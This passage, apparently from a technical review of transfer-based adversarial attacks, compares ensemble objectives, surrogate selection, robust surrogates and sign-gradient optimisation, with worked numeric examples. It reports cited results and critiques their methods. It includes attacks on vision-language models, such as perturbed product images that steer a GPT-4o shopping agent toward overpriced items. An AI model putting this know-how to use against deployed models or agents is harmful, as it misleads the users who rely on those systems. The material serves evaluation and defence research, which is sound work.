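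Papers disagree about who proposed each averaging method. *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability* (2021) credits probability averaging to Liu and colleagues (2016) and the other two methods, including loss averaging, to Dong and colleagues. Chen and colleagues credit loss averaging to the 2016 paper. There is some support for both readings, because the 2016 paper's formula averages probabilities, but its procedure computes a separate update for each network and adds the updates together.

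An evaluator should also check which version of the objective a paper ran. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) sets out the loss average but then adopts logit averaging, which it calls simple and effective. Chen and colleagues start from the population objective but use logit averaging for all the attacks they compared against.

### Three candidate images

The choice can matter a great deal. Suppose that there are two surrogates, A and B, and one target, all of them binary classifiers. An image fools a model if it brings the model's probability for the true class below 0.5. The attacker has three candidate images within the budget:

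| True-class probability | Surrogate A | Surrogate B | Target | Models fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.05 | target only |
| Candidate 2 | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.75 | A only |
| Candidate 3 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | all three |

The next table scores the candidates under five rules, and lower scores are better. In a binary classifier, only the difference between the two logits affects the predicted probabilities. This difference is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), so averaging logits means averaging log-odds.

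| Rule | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the target (white-box) | −3.00 | −0.29 | −1.20 | 1 |
| Average loss on A and B | −0.43 | −2.04 | −1.50 | 2 |
| Average probability on A and B | 0.65 | 0.435 | 0.225 | 3 |
| Average log-odds on A and B | 0.63 | −1.08 | −1.24 | 3 |
| Highest loss on either surrogate | −0.36 | −0.16 | −1.39 | 3 |

The white-box attacker picks candidate 1, which lowers the target's probability to 0.05. A transfer attacker cannot know this. Both surrogates still classify candidate 1 correctly, and it ranks last under all three averages.

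The candidate with the lowest average loss does not necessarily fool the most models. Minimizing the average loss selects candidate 2, which fools only surrogate A and fails on the target. Compared with candidate 3, it lowers A's probability from 0.20 to 0.02, which reduces A's loss by 2.3 even though A was already wrong. It also raises B's probability from 0.25 to 0.85, which makes B's wrong answer right but adds only 1.2 to B's loss.

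More surrogates would not necessarily help. If F consists of these three models with equal weight, the population objective is −1.29, −1.45 and −1.40 for the three candidates. Even an attacker who could compute this objective exactly would choose the image that fools only one model over the image that fools all three.

Averaging logits only narrowly gets the right answer here. If candidate 2 brought A's probability down to 0.01 instead of 0.02, its average log-odds would be −1.43 and it would be chosen wrongly. Averaging probabilities is safer in this respect because a probability can't go below zero, so candidate 2 would still score 0.425 even if A's probability were zero.

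Averaging the untargeted loss causes trouble because that loss has no lower limit. In a binary problem, a targeted attack on the other class has the same goal, but its loss, −log(1 − p_y), cannot fall below zero. With this loss, the averages are 1.06, 0.96 and 0.26, and candidate 3 is clearly the best. Once a surrogate is thoroughly fooled, its targeted loss is close to zero, so fooling it further barely lowers the average.

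### Which surrogate steers the gradient

The same effect appears during the attack, because the objective determines how much each surrogate influences the next step. For a binary classifier, the gradient of log p_y is 1 − p_y times the gradient of the log-odds. When p_y is small this factor is almost 1, so a fooled surrogate contributes strongly. A surrogate that still confidently gives the true class contributes little. The table shows the weight each objective puts on a surrogate's log-odds gradient, and B's share of the total weight at candidate 2:

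| Objective | Relative weight on each surrogate | B's share at candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss, untargeted | 1 − p_y | 13% |
| Average logits | equal | 50% |
| Average probabilities | p_y(1 − p_y) | 87% |
| Average loss, targeted | p_y | 98% |
| Highest surrogate loss | all on the worst surrogate | 100% |

Candidate 2 does not yet fool surrogate B. Averaging the untargeted losses still puts most of the weight on A. Averaging the probabilities works much better here, but it gives the most weight to surrogates with intermediate probabilities. If B's probability were 0.999, its share of the weight would drop to about 5%.

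*Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2024) finds the same p(1 − p) factor for probability averaging. It ranks logit averaging first, probability averaging second and loss averaging third, partly because logit averaging produces a larger gradient. That seems a weak reason, because many of these attacks rescale the gradient or use only its sign. In those attacks, the surrogates' relative weights affect the step, but the gradient's overall size does not.

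### What the comparisons found

Dong and colleagues compared the three averages on four ImageNet networks, attacking three at a time and testing on the fourth. The attacks were untargeted, with ε = 16/255. These are the success rates on the held-out network for their momentum attack:

| Held-out network | Logits | Probabilities | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 87.9% | 83.3% | 81.9% |
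| Inception v4 | 81.2% | 77.4% | 72.5% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 76.5% | 73.9% | 70.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 69.6% | 67.0% | 65.2% |

Logit averaging did best in every case, beating loss averaging by 4 to 9 percentage points. It also did best on every held-out network with the two other attacks Dong and colleagues tried. They suggest that logits preserve more detail about each model's output. The weights in the previous table may also explain the result, since loss averaging gives the least weight to surrogates the attack has not yet fooled.

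A result from the 2017 competition that Dong and colleagues' methods won seems to point the other way. One of the attacks in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* used loss averaging, which beat probability averaging at the same number of iterations. But that comparison was for targeted attacks, and the sign of the loss makes the difference. By Jensen's inequality, which relates the logarithm of an average to the average of logarithms,

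$$-\log\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} p_t^{(i)}\right) \;\le\; -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p_t^{(i)}$$

The left-hand side is the targeted loss of the combined classifier, and the right-hand side is the average targeted loss. Reducing the average therefore lowers an upper bound on the combined classifier's loss. The report on the competition adds that loss averaging is easier to optimise because it separates the models instead of combining them inside one logarithm.

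For untargeted attacks, the inequality gives no such guarantee. The average of the log-probabilities is at most the log of the average probability and can be far below it. Candidate 2 has an average loss of −2.04, while the log of its average probability is −0.83.

A targeted attack that averages the surrogates' probabilities can fail on some of those surrogates, even though it uses their gradients. When Liu and colleagues (2016) attacked four networks at once, VGG-16 predicted the chosen class for 97% to 99% of the images whenever it was one of the four. The other surrogates did so for only 63% to 90%. Liu and colleagues point out that the objective doesn't directly require any individual network to predict the chosen class. A few surrogates that assign the class a high probability can make the average high enough.

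For untargeted attacks on similar classifiers, logit averaging looks like the best default of the three. For targeted attacks, the evidence favours loss averaging over probability averaging, but the competition result doesn't cover logit averaging.

Averaging logits or probabilities requires surrogates with the same list of classes, so surrogates with different lists must be combined by adding their losses. *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction* (2023) attacks object detectors and segmentation models (which label every pixel), whose losses can differ greatly in size. In a plain average, the surrogates with large losses dominate and the attack does worse on the rest. The paper proposes adjusting the weights for each image so that the attack succeeds on every surrogate. Similar scale problems can arise with image encoders, where the loss compares embeddings instead of class probabilities.

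### Minimising the worst surrogate loss

An attacker who wants to fool every surrogate can say so directly, by minimising the highest loss in the set:

$$\min_x \; \max_{i} \; \ell(f_i(x)) \quad \text{subject to } \|x - x_{\text{nat}}\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

In *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) describe this as a game in which the attacker picks the image and an opponent then picks non-negative weights w_i, summing to one, that maximize the weighted loss. The opponent does this by putting all the weight on the surrogate with the highest loss, which gives the formula above.

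In practice, this makes the optimisation unstable, because the entire weight can jump from one surrogate to another between steps. Wang and colleagues therefore penalise weights that are far from equal:

$$\min_x \max_{w} \; \sum_{i=1}^{T} w_i \, \ell(f_i(x)) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left(w_i - \frac{1}{T}\right)^2$$

When γ is near zero, this is the worst-case problem, and as γ grows it approaches the ordinary average. The algorithm alternates between one gradient step on the image and one on the weights. It takes little more computation than plain averaging, since nearly all the work is in computing the input gradients.

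They tested it on four digit classifiers with ε = 0.2, using an untargeted loss based on the gap between logits. The first four columns show each model's accuracy on the attacked images:

| Objective | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Images that fooled all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 1.05% | 0.07% | 41.10% | 35.03% | 48.17% |
| Worst-case, with penalty | 2.47% | 0.37% | 7.39% | 5.81% | 90.16% |

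Models C and D were harder to fool, and minimising the mean loss allowed the attack to do poorly on them. The worst-case version's success rate was about one percentage point lower on A and B and about 30 points higher on C and D. Its mean success rate over the four models was also higher, at 96% against 81% for the attack that minimised the mean loss. The same thing evidently happens with real networks as with Candidate 2, which may be an artificial example.

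An evaluator can also use the final weights as a rough measure of which surrogates are hardest to fool, because they put the four models in the same order as their accuracy under attack. Model D's weight rose to 0.45 early in the attack, then settled at about 0.3 once the attack had made progress against that model.

*Min-Max Optimization without Gradients* (2019) applies the idea to pairs of a model and an image class, using one perturbation for all pairs. The learned weights again greatly improved the attack on the hardest pair, compared with minimising the average.

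### When the worst case is the wrong goal

Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, also wanted to fool every model in a known set, but they counted errors instead of measuring loss. Sometimes no single perturbation within the budget fools all the models, so they let the attacker choose at random among several and maximised the chance of fooling whichever model was hardest to fool.

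Their analysis of linear classifiers explains why attacking a combined model can fail. A model that the image already fools still contributes to the combined gradient, and may pull the search in an unhelpful direction. The search can also stop too early, as soon as the combined model is wrong. It could stop at Candidate 2, for example, where the true class has an average probability of 0.435, so the combined classifier makes a mistake, but B still gives the true class a probability of 0.85.

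They replaced the log-probability with a hinge loss, which is positive while a model is right and zero once it is wrong. In the binary example, the loss is the larger of 2p_y − 1 and zero. Candidates 1, 2 and 3 then have average losses of 0.30, 0.35 and 0, so minimizing the equal-weight average picks candidate 3.

On five ImageNet networks with a small L2 budget, they compared this loss with an attack on the averaged logits:

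| Attack | Mean accuracy of the networks | Accuracy of the hardest network, image by image |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged logits | 26.2% | 55% |
| Equal-weight average of hinge losses | 16.2% | 36% |
| Hinge losses with reweighting and random choice | 15.1% | 24.2% |

For the first two attacks, the last column is the share of images that at least one network still classified correctly. More than half the images failed to fool at least one of the five networks, even though the mean accuracy was only 26.2%. Most of the improvement in the mean came from changing the loss while keeping the weights equal. The two attacks also used different optimisers and probably different numbers of steps, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the loss.

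*Strength in Numbers* (2018), a study of defences, found the opposite when it attacked four adversarially trained networks that classified images jointly. Minimising the mean of the attacker's losses produced a much stronger attack than minimising the maximum, and clipping each network's loss made the attack weaker. However, the goals were different. To defeat a joint classifier, the attacker only has to make the combined answer wrong, so it helps to keep lowering the attacker's loss on a vulnerable network, whose confident mistake can outweigh a correct answer from another.

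Yao and colleagues show how disagreement between models can inflate an average loss. For squared error, the average loss over a set of models equals the loss of their mean prediction plus the variance of the predictions. With the probabilities in the example, the average squared error on A and B is 0.49 for candidate 2, about a third of it variance, and 0.60 for candidate 3, with almost no variance. The attacker wants a high error, so choosing by squared error gives the right candidate. But Yao and colleagues treat variance as helping the attacker, and recommend surrogates that are both strong and diverse. That may be good advice for choosing surrogates, but high variance at a given image can simply mean that the attack works on some models and fails on others.

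None of these worst-case experiments tested attacks on a held-out target. Wang and colleagues, like Perdomo and Singer, measured success on the models they attacked, so these were white-box attacks on several models at once. Perdomo and Singer note that attacks on a combined classifier transfer well, even though they are poor at fooling all its members at once.

The worst-case rule may not transfer as well, because the hardest surrogate may be an unusual model that has little in common with the target, and the rule would use much of the budget on it. A hinge loss gives no gradient once a surrogate makes a mistake, but Szegedy and colleagues' earliest results showed that images barely across one network's boundary often fail to fool another. A transfer attacker probably wants some margin on every surrogate, which calls for a loss that levels off only after the model is clearly wrong.

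## Choosing the surrogate models

After choosing an objective, an attacker must decide which models to average over. The number of surrogates, how much they differ from one another and how closely they resemble the target all matter. These factors are hard to study separately because a larger set usually contains more designs and is more likely to include a model related to the target.

### What each doubling buys

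The best evidence on number comes from Liu and colleagues (2024). From their pool of 64 ImageNet classifiers, they drew random sets of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to all 64. They ran a targeted attack on 100 images with ε = 8/255, using cat, car, ship, deer and bird in turn as the chosen class. The seven targets were Swin transformers, ConvNeXts and ResNeXts, none of which were in the pool. For each target and class, the attack success rate rose roughly along a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of surrogates T:

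$$\text{success rate} = \alpha \log T + C$$

If the logarithm is to base 2, C is the fitted success rate with one surrogate and α is the gain from each doubling, since

$$\alpha \log_2(2T) - \alpha \log_2 T = \alpha$$

Each doubling of the number of surrogates gives the same gain but requires twice as many additional models as the previous doubling. Going from one surrogate to two takes one more model, while going from 32 to 64 takes 32 more. On this curve, the 33rd surrogate adds only about 4% of what the second one did.

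Liu and colleagues report an overall improvement of more than 30% on ordinary classifiers. If this means percentage points gained between one surrogate and 64, each of the six doublings adds a little over 5 points. They also report that C varies with the target, the chosen class and the attack settings, while targets with the same architecture share the same α for a given class. The claim about α is best treated as tentative because they tested only seven targets.

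The paper fits the target's loss with straight lines against log T, where T is the number of surrogates. On such a line, T has to grow exponentially to keep the loss falling at a steady rate, so the paper's description of the loss as falling exponentially with T is confusing.

The fit describes an average over many possible sets of models. When T was small, the success rate varied greatly with which models were drawn, as expected with a pool ranging from AlexNet to recent transformers. The mean squared error of the fitted lines was between 0.0023 and 0.0040 on a 0 to 1 scale, so a typical measurement was 5 or 6 percentage points off the line, about as much as the success rate gains when T doubles.

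Results also vary less at large T partly because all the sets come from the same pool of 64 models. Two random sets of 32 will share about half their members, and there is only one possible set of 64. An attacker with a different 64 models might get a noticeably different result. An evaluation that uses only one or two surrogates should therefore repeat the attack with several choices of surrogate and report the spread.

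The linear trend must flatten eventually, because a success rate cannot exceed 100%. Liu and colleagues had to cut ε to 2/255 to see the same trend in an untargeted attack, because a larger budget quickly took the success rate to its maximum. The trend also depended on the optimiser. A basic momentum attack still improved with more surrogates, but its success rate fell below the linear trend because the surrogates' gradients increasingly conflicted.

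### Defended targets

Liu and colleagues then turned the same 64 undefended surrogates on six defended targets. Two of these were adversarially trained, meaning that their developers had attacked the training images during training so that the model would learn to resist such changes. The other four clean up the image before classifying it:

- JPEG compression
- bit depth reduction, which rounds pixel values to fewer levels
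- HGD, a network trained to remove adversarial perturbations
- DiffPure, which adds noise to the image and removes it with a diffusion model

The success rate rose with log T on all six. Using many surrogates raised it by more than 70% on HGD, more than 30% on DiffPure and more than 20% on the adversarially trained models. If these are again percentage points gained over six doublings, each doubling added an average of at least about 12 points on HGD, 5 on DiffPure and 3 on the adversarially trained models.

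This is a serious problem for anyone who has tested a defence against transfer from one or two surrogates, because a low success rate may mainly reflect the small number of surrogates. The result is probably weaker evidence about adversarial training in general than Liu and colleagues suggest. Their two adversarially trained targets use methods from 2016 and 2017, and more recent robust models have resisted transfer from undefended surrogates much better, at least at smaller budgets.

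### Diminishing returns on GPT-4o

*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (Qian and Kang, 2026) found that the gains from adding surrogates were much less even in attacks on shopping agents. Qian and Kang built 200 mock shopping pages, each showing one cheap and one expensive item. The model receives a screenshot and an instruction with a price constraint, and answers with the coordinates of the item it would click. The attack changes only the expensive item's picture, with ε = 8/255, and succeeds if the model picks that item despite the price constraint. Without an attack, GPT-4o picked the expensive item 2% of the time.

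The surrogates were open vision-language models, which take an image and text as input and produce text:

| Surrogates | Success on GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 13% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 16% |
| Qwen-VL and LLaVA-1.6 | 41% |
| Adding MiniGPT-4 | 43% |
| Adding InternVL | 45% |

If each row adds to the one before, the last attack used four surrogates. The second surrogate added 25 to 28 points, and the next two together added 4. Under the logarithmic fit, going from two surrogates to four should have added as much as going from one to two.

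Qian and Kang suggest that attacks transfer mostly because they target what CLIP-based models have in common. (CLIP is a family of models trained to match images with captions, and many vision-language models use its image encoder.) If so, using the first two surrogates together already cancels most of what is specific to either one, and adding more models of the same kind improves transfer little.

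This is plausible, but the evidence is limited. The authors call the values descriptive, and a difference of 4 points is only eight of the 200 scenarios. They added the surrogates in a single order and tested one target, so a different third model might have helped more. The percentages are also hard to interpret because each page had only two items, so a model that chose at random would pick the expensive one half the time.

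The two studies do not really contradict each other, because Liu and colleagues averaged over many random sets from 26 families of classifier, while Qian and Kang followed one set of four as it grew. Their results show that an attacker cannot assume the next doubling will bring the same gain as the first. The clearest practical lesson is not to rely on a single surrogate.

### Changing the surrogates during the attack

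Each surrogate used in an attack step adds a forward and a backward pass, which is why most earlier attacks used fewer than five surrogates. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* proposes keeping a larger pool and picking a small random group from it at each step.

In the previous section's training analogy, where surrogates correspond to training images, this is like training on small random batches instead of the whole dataset. Each step follows a noisy estimate of the gradient over all the surrogates, but over many steps the perturbation has to work on all of them.

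The experiments used a pool of 20 ImageNet classifiers and untargeted attacks of ten steps, with ε = 16/255. There were eight targets, four of them defended. With a basic momentum attack, the average success rates were:

| Surrogates at each step | Average success rate | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| The same 4 | 72.6% | 1 |
| A changing 4 out of 20 | 88.4% | 1 |
| All 20 | 93.2% | 5 |

Changing the group gave about three quarters of the benefit of using all 20 models, with a fifth of the computation. Across eight attack methods, it beat a fixed group by an average of 8.5 points. The strongest methods gained only about 3 points, but they already succeeded more than 92% of the time with a fixed group, which left little room for improvement.

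A smaller test isolates the effect better. Adversarial examples made with three fixed surrogates fooled four defended targets 30.8% of the time on average. Adding a fourth model to the pool while still using three per step raised this to 35.1%, and using all four at every step gave 35.2%. Nearly all the gain came from using the fourth model at some point in the attack.

When the attack used two surrogates per step, learning which models to pick worked about as well as picking them at random (83.0% and 83.5% success). Picking at random but reusing no model until all had been used worked slightly better, at 85.5%. This method guarantees that a ten-step attack uses all 20 surrogates, whereas the others may leave some out.

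With four surrogates per step, the success rate rose quickly as the pool grew from 4 to 20 models and more slowly from 20 to 40. With ε = 16/255 and no target class, the attack already succeeded 88% of the time with a pool of 20. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the slowdown was another case of diminishing returns from redundant surrogates and how much came from the success rate approaching 100%.

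### How varied the set should be

The scaling experiments cannot separate the effect of the number of surrogates from that of their variety, because a random set of four covers at most four designs while the full pool of 64 covers 26. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* also compares sets of four surrogates, either all from the same family (VGG, ResNet, DPN or DenseNet) or one from each.

Two of the eight targets, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121, were themselves members of the VGG and DenseNet sets, which inflates the published averages for those families. Leaving them out gives these averages for the remaining six targets, two transformers and four defended models:

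| Surrogate set | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Four VGGs | 55.2% |
| Four ResNets | 65.6% |
| Four DPNs | 67.4% |
| Four DenseNets | 69.9% |
| One from each family | 71.9% |

The mixed set did best, but only 2 points better than the four DenseNets, the best single family. The choice of family made much more difference, with almost 15 points between the best and the worst. The mixed set is therefore most useful to an attacker who doesn't know which family is best. It beat the average family by about 7 points and avoids the risk of picking a weak family such as the VGGs.

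The mixed set contained only one model from each of the four families, so some of the difference may come from those four models being good surrogates individually. The models also differed only in architecture. The same is true of Liu and colleagues' pool, in which 62 of the 64 surrogates were trained only on the standard ImageNet training set. Neither study therefore shows how much an attacker would gain by varying the training data, which may well matter more against a private model.

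### Relatives of the target

A varied set of surrogates is useful when the attacker doesn't know the target's design, but a close relative of the target is usually better when the attacker does. In Liu and colleagues' comparison of optimisers, the surrogate pool contained five ordinary ResNets and two wide ones, and the easiest target to fool was a ResNeXt-50, a variant of the ResNet design. Their preferred attack succeeded on it 77% to 79% of the time, against 58% to 65% for a Swin transformer and a ConvNeXt. The ResNeXt may simply be a weaker model, but Liu and colleagues (2016) had also found that attacks succeeded more often on held-out ResNets than on other targets when other ResNets were among the surrogates.

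With vision-language models, the surrogate and the target can be much more closely related. The target may contain a public image encoder that the attacker can use as a surrogate, as in the hypothetical case in the access table.

Write E for the encoder, h = E(x) for the features it passes on, and ℓ for the attacker's loss at the end of the full model. The gradient that a white-box attacker would follow is

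$$\nabla_x \ell = J_E(x)^{\top} \, \nabla_h \ell$$

where the matrix J_E(x) describes how each feature responds to each pixel, and the second factor how the loss responds to each feature. The attack is partly white-box because the encoder's weights give the attacker the first factor but not the second.

In place of the second factor, the attacker usually tries to move the image's features as far as possible from their original values or towards those of another image. If the target uses the encoder's weights unchanged, the attacker can measure this movement exactly and knows what the language model will receive. If the target's encoder is unrelated, the attacker doesn't know whether the target's features have moved at all.

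Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Grounding-Driven Attack*. A perturbation made on one encoder must change the output of the target's encoder, and that change must then alter the language model's text. The first obstacle is removed when the surrogate and target share an encoder.

They tested untargeted attacks on image captioning with 1,000 photographs. An attack succeeded if a separate model judged that the new caption no longer fitted the original photograph. Most of the attacks used the encoder CLIP ViT-L/14 as the surrogate. For comparison, they adapted an older attack that used all of BLIP-2, a vision-language model with a different encoder. The table shows their own attack, the strongest earlier encoder attack (VT-Attack) and the attack made on BLIP-2:

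| Target | Target's encoder | Own attack (CLIP surrogate) | VT-Attack (CLIP surrogate) | Attack made on BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 59.4% |
| LLaVA | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 55.4% | 46.0% | 28.4% |
| InternVL3 | InternViT | 41.2% | 31.6% | 23.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | its own transformer | 39.0% | 31.4% | 26.8% |
| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP | 38.6% | 27.6% | 84.4% (white-box) |
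| Kimi-VL | MoonViT | 33.2% | 28.2% | 23.2% |

The two targets that share the surrogate's encoder were the easiest to fool. LLaVA was only slightly easier to fool than the others when the attack came from BLIP-2 (last column), so its larger gap under the CLIP attacks probably comes from the shared encoder rather than from general weakness. OpenFlamingo was by far the easiest transfer target in every column, but it also misclassified 54% of unaltered images in a separate test, so its 99.8% is poor evidence about the effect of sharing an encoder.

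VT-Attack is the better guide to what a fixed perturbation budget allows. Zhang and colleagues give ε = 8/255 for their own attack, but in their formula this is the average limit over all pixels. Each pixel gets at least a fifth of that value, and the rest goes mostly to regions that match the image's caption, where the limit can exceed 8/255.

The advantage of a shared encoder also shrank on another task. When the targets classified small CIFAR-10 photographs, Zhang and colleagues' attack raised LLaVA's error rate by 58 points and those of the four models with other encoders by 41 to 56 points.

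Qian and Kang found a larger drop. Their attack succeeded 82% of the time in the CLIP ViT-L/14 reference case, 52% with EVA-CLIP, 45% with SigLIP and 39% with InternViT. The success rate fell least with EVA-CLIP, the closest relative of CLIP among the three. However, Qian and Kang call this a preliminary probe, and the 82% is the same as their white-box result. The drop of 30 to 43 points therefore seems to reflect the difference between a white-box attack and a transfer attack, rather than between transfer to related and unrelated encoders.

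An attacker whose surrogate shares the target's image encoder can still be badly wrong about which parts of an image the language model uses. Zhang and colleagues tested this with LLaVA, which contains a CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder. They compared the 20% of image patches to which the encoder gave the most weight with the 20% that mattered most to LLaVA when it wrote a caption. The number of patches in both groups, divided by the number in at least one, was 0.112, while two groups picked at random would score about 0.111. Regions chosen by matching the image to a caption overlapped more with LLaVA's, scoring 0.223.

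This helps explain why an attack on the shared encoder succeeded against LLaVA only about half the time. The attacker can reliably disturb the features, but may waste much of the budget on features that the language model doesn't use.

### Do robustly trained models make better surrogates?

Awad and colleagues found that adversarially trained models make good surrogates, even though they are harder to fool. They took 36 architectures with ordinary ImageNet weights and trained a robust version of each, using the same method and a training budget of 2/255. For the transfer test, they used four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, with the ordinary and robust versions of each. All the attacks were untargeted, used a single surrogate and had ε = 16/255.

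In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) ran nine untargeted attacks on 181 models. They took published robust models from the public benchmark RobustBench and used its perturbation budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. For their robust surrogates, they chose the least robust, the median and the most robust model on each dataset, as measured by a white-box attack.

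The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the targets lost on ImageNet in each study, compared with unaltered images. The second column averages over all of Awad and colleagues' surrogates of each type. The third averages over Fenaux and colleagues' nine attacks and uses their median robust surrogate.

| Surrogate and target | Awad and colleagues, ε = 16/255 | Fenaux and colleagues, ε = 4/255 |
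|---|---|---|
| Ordinary surrogate, ordinary target | 45.4 | 33.2 |
| Robust surrogate, ordinary target | 51.7 | 8.2 |
| Ordinary surrogate, robust target | 16.2 | 1.7 |
| Robust surrogate, robust target | 51.2 | 4.2 |

In both studies, robust surrogates worked better than ordinary ones against robust targets. Against ordinary targets, robust surrogates did slightly better in the first study and far worse in the second. Fenaux and colleagues also found that they did far worse against ordinary targets on CIFAR-10, where robust surrogates raised the error rate from 6% to between 21% and 28%, and ordinary surrogates raised it to 77%.

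The budget is probably the main reason. Awad and colleagues attacked at 16/255, eight times the budget their robust models had been trained to resist. Those models had only 3% to 13% accuracy under a white-box attack at 5/255, so at 16/255 the attacker could easily fool the surrogate and push images well past its decision boundary. At 4/255, a robust surrogate may still classify many of the attacked images correctly, and images that don't fool the surrogate are unlikely to fool other models.

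The results for LGV, one of the nine attacks, support this explanation, because the surrogate seems to have become useful again once it was less robust. Before attacking the surrogate, LGV trains it further with a high learning rate and no adversarial examples. Fenaux and colleagues suspect that this undoes the robust training. With the median robust surrogate, LGV lowered the accuracy of ordinary ImageNet targets by 30.8 points, while none of the other attacks lowered it by more than 11.

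The choice of models also matters. Awad and colleagues compared each architecture with a robustly trained copy of itself, which better isolates the effect of robust training on a surrogate. Fenaux and colleagues compared different models from different sources, so some of their gap may come from architecture. However, Awad and colleagues trained all their robust models with the same method, which made the robust surrogates and targets unusually similar and may have inflated the 51.2. Fenaux and colleagues' robust models came from many research groups, which is closer to attacking an unknown robust target.

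The attacks also differed. Awad and colleagues used one momentum method that was not among the nine attacks, and it averages gradients over a series of darkened copies of the image. Two of the nine, BIA and SSAH, did slightly better with ordinary surrogates even against robust ImageNet targets, although both were weak throughout.

Awad and colleagues' full results also show that an ordinary surrogate closely related to the target can work better than a robust, unrelated one. Against ordinary targets, the robust version of the surrogate did better than the ordinary version in 27 of the 32 pairs. The five exceptions include all three pairs in which surrogate and target came from the same family, such as DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-201. Robust surrogates therefore help most when the attacker doesn't know the target's architecture.

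Their explanation is that robust training makes a model rely on features that other models also use. When they mapped which pixels mattered to DenseNet-121 in a picture of an ostrich, these were mostly on the head, body and legs for the robust version, and on feather texture and patches of background for the ordinary one. This is only an illustration, but Liu and colleagues saw something similar when their perturbations began to look like the chosen class as they added surrogates. Attacks that use many ordinary surrogates and attacks that use a robust one may both exploit the same shared features.

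### More robustness among robust models

Fenaux and colleagues also asked whether, among robust models, the more robust ones make better surrogates. They ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by accuracy under a white-box attack, picked one at random from each tenth of the ranking and used each one to attack the other defended models. For each of the nine attacks, they calculated the correlation between the surrogate's robustness and the attack's success. They found coefficients ranging from −0.5 to 0.5 and concluded that robustness was not a significant factor.

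This doesn't contradict Awad and colleagues, who compared robust surrogates with ordinary ones. Only ten of the 68 models served as surrogates, so the evidence is weaker than the total implies. With ten data points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship. It also covered only defended targets, so it doesn't show whether a slightly robust surrogate would beat a very robust one against an ordinary model.

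### The value of knowing about the defence

If the best surrogate depends on whether the target is defended, a company that announces its defence is helping the attacker. Fenaux and colleagues estimated how much by treating the choice as a game. The defender deploys an ordinary or a robust model, and the attacker chooses an ordinary or a robust surrogate. For one of the strongest attacks, VNI-FGSM, the target's error rates on ImageNet were:

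| | Ordinary target | Robust target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary surrogate | 58.2% | 30.0% |
| Robust surrogate | 34.8% | 36.4% |

If the attacker knows the defender's choice, the defender does best to deploy the robust model. The attacker then uses a robust surrogate, and the error rate is 36.4%. If the choice is secret, the defender can do slightly better by deploying the ordinary model about 22% of the time. Both surrogates then give the same expected error rate of 36.1%, about 0.3 percentage points lower than when the attacker knows the choice.

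Across the nine attacks and two datasets, disclosure helped the attacker in 11 of 18 cases, by at most 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose among the attacks, the gain was 0.18 points on ImageNet and zero on CIFAR-10. Fenaux and colleagues take this as evidence that transparency can conflict with security. They are right about the direction of the effect, but it is tiny, and a defender could avoid it only by sometimes deploying an undefended model.

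The game probably understates how much real attackers would gain from knowing which kind of target they face. It assumes that the defender cares only about accuracy on attacked images, so the attacker can already guess that the target is probably robust. But robust training lowers accuracy on ordinary images (88% against 94% for the CIFAR-10 models in the study), and many developers may decide against it. If an attacker thinks the two kinds of target are equally likely, the ordinary surrogate is the better choice, with an average error rate of 44.1% based on the table above. Knowing the kind of target would raise this to 47.3%, a gain of 3.2 points.

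A transfer attack can be much weaker if it uses the wrong kind of surrogate. Against defended CIFAR-10 models, the best attack with ordinary surrogates raised the error rate by 4.6 points, while the best with a robust surrogate raised it by 17.2. On ImageNet, using the robust surrogate roughly doubled the increase in error. Fenaux et al. point out that existing benchmarks of transfer attacks use only undefended surrogates and so overstate how well defended models resist transfer. Evaluations of defended models should include at least one robust surrogate. Neither Fenaux et al. nor Awad et al. tested a set that combined robust and ordinary surrogates, which would be a natural choice for an attacker who doesn't know whether the target is defended.

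## Optimising the perturbation inside the L-infinity budget

Once the attacker has an objective and some surrogates, they search for an image within the budget that does well on the objective. Almost every method uses some version of the same step, which moves each pixel value up or down by a fixed amount, depending on the sign of its gradient.

### Why the step uses the sign of the gradient

Write g for the gradient of the attacker's loss at the original image and δ for the change to the image. If the change is small,

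$$\ell(x_{\text{nat}} + \delta) \approx \ell(x_{\text{nat}}) + \sum_j g_j \delta_j$$

Each term in the sum involves one pixel value, and the budget limits each pixel value separately, so the attacker can minimise the terms one at a time. Since δ_j must lie between −ε and ε, the term g_jδ_j cannot go below −ε|g_j|. It reaches that value when δ_j is −ε for a positive gradient and +ε for a negative one. The best step is therefore

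$$\delta = -\varepsilon \, \operatorname{sign}(g), \quad \text{which lowers } \ell \text{ by about } \varepsilon \sum_j |g_j|$$

The size of a pixel's gradient doesn't affect how far the pixel moves, because changing one pixel uses up none of another's allowance. It would matter under an L2 budget, where all pixels share one allowance and the best step is proportional to the gradient g.

The derivation assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant over the step. It also ignores the limits of the pixel scale, even though a pure white pixel cannot get brighter.

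### A four-pixel example

Suppose the target is a linear model with four pixels, and the attacker wants to lower its score for the true class. The surrogate is also linear but has different weights:

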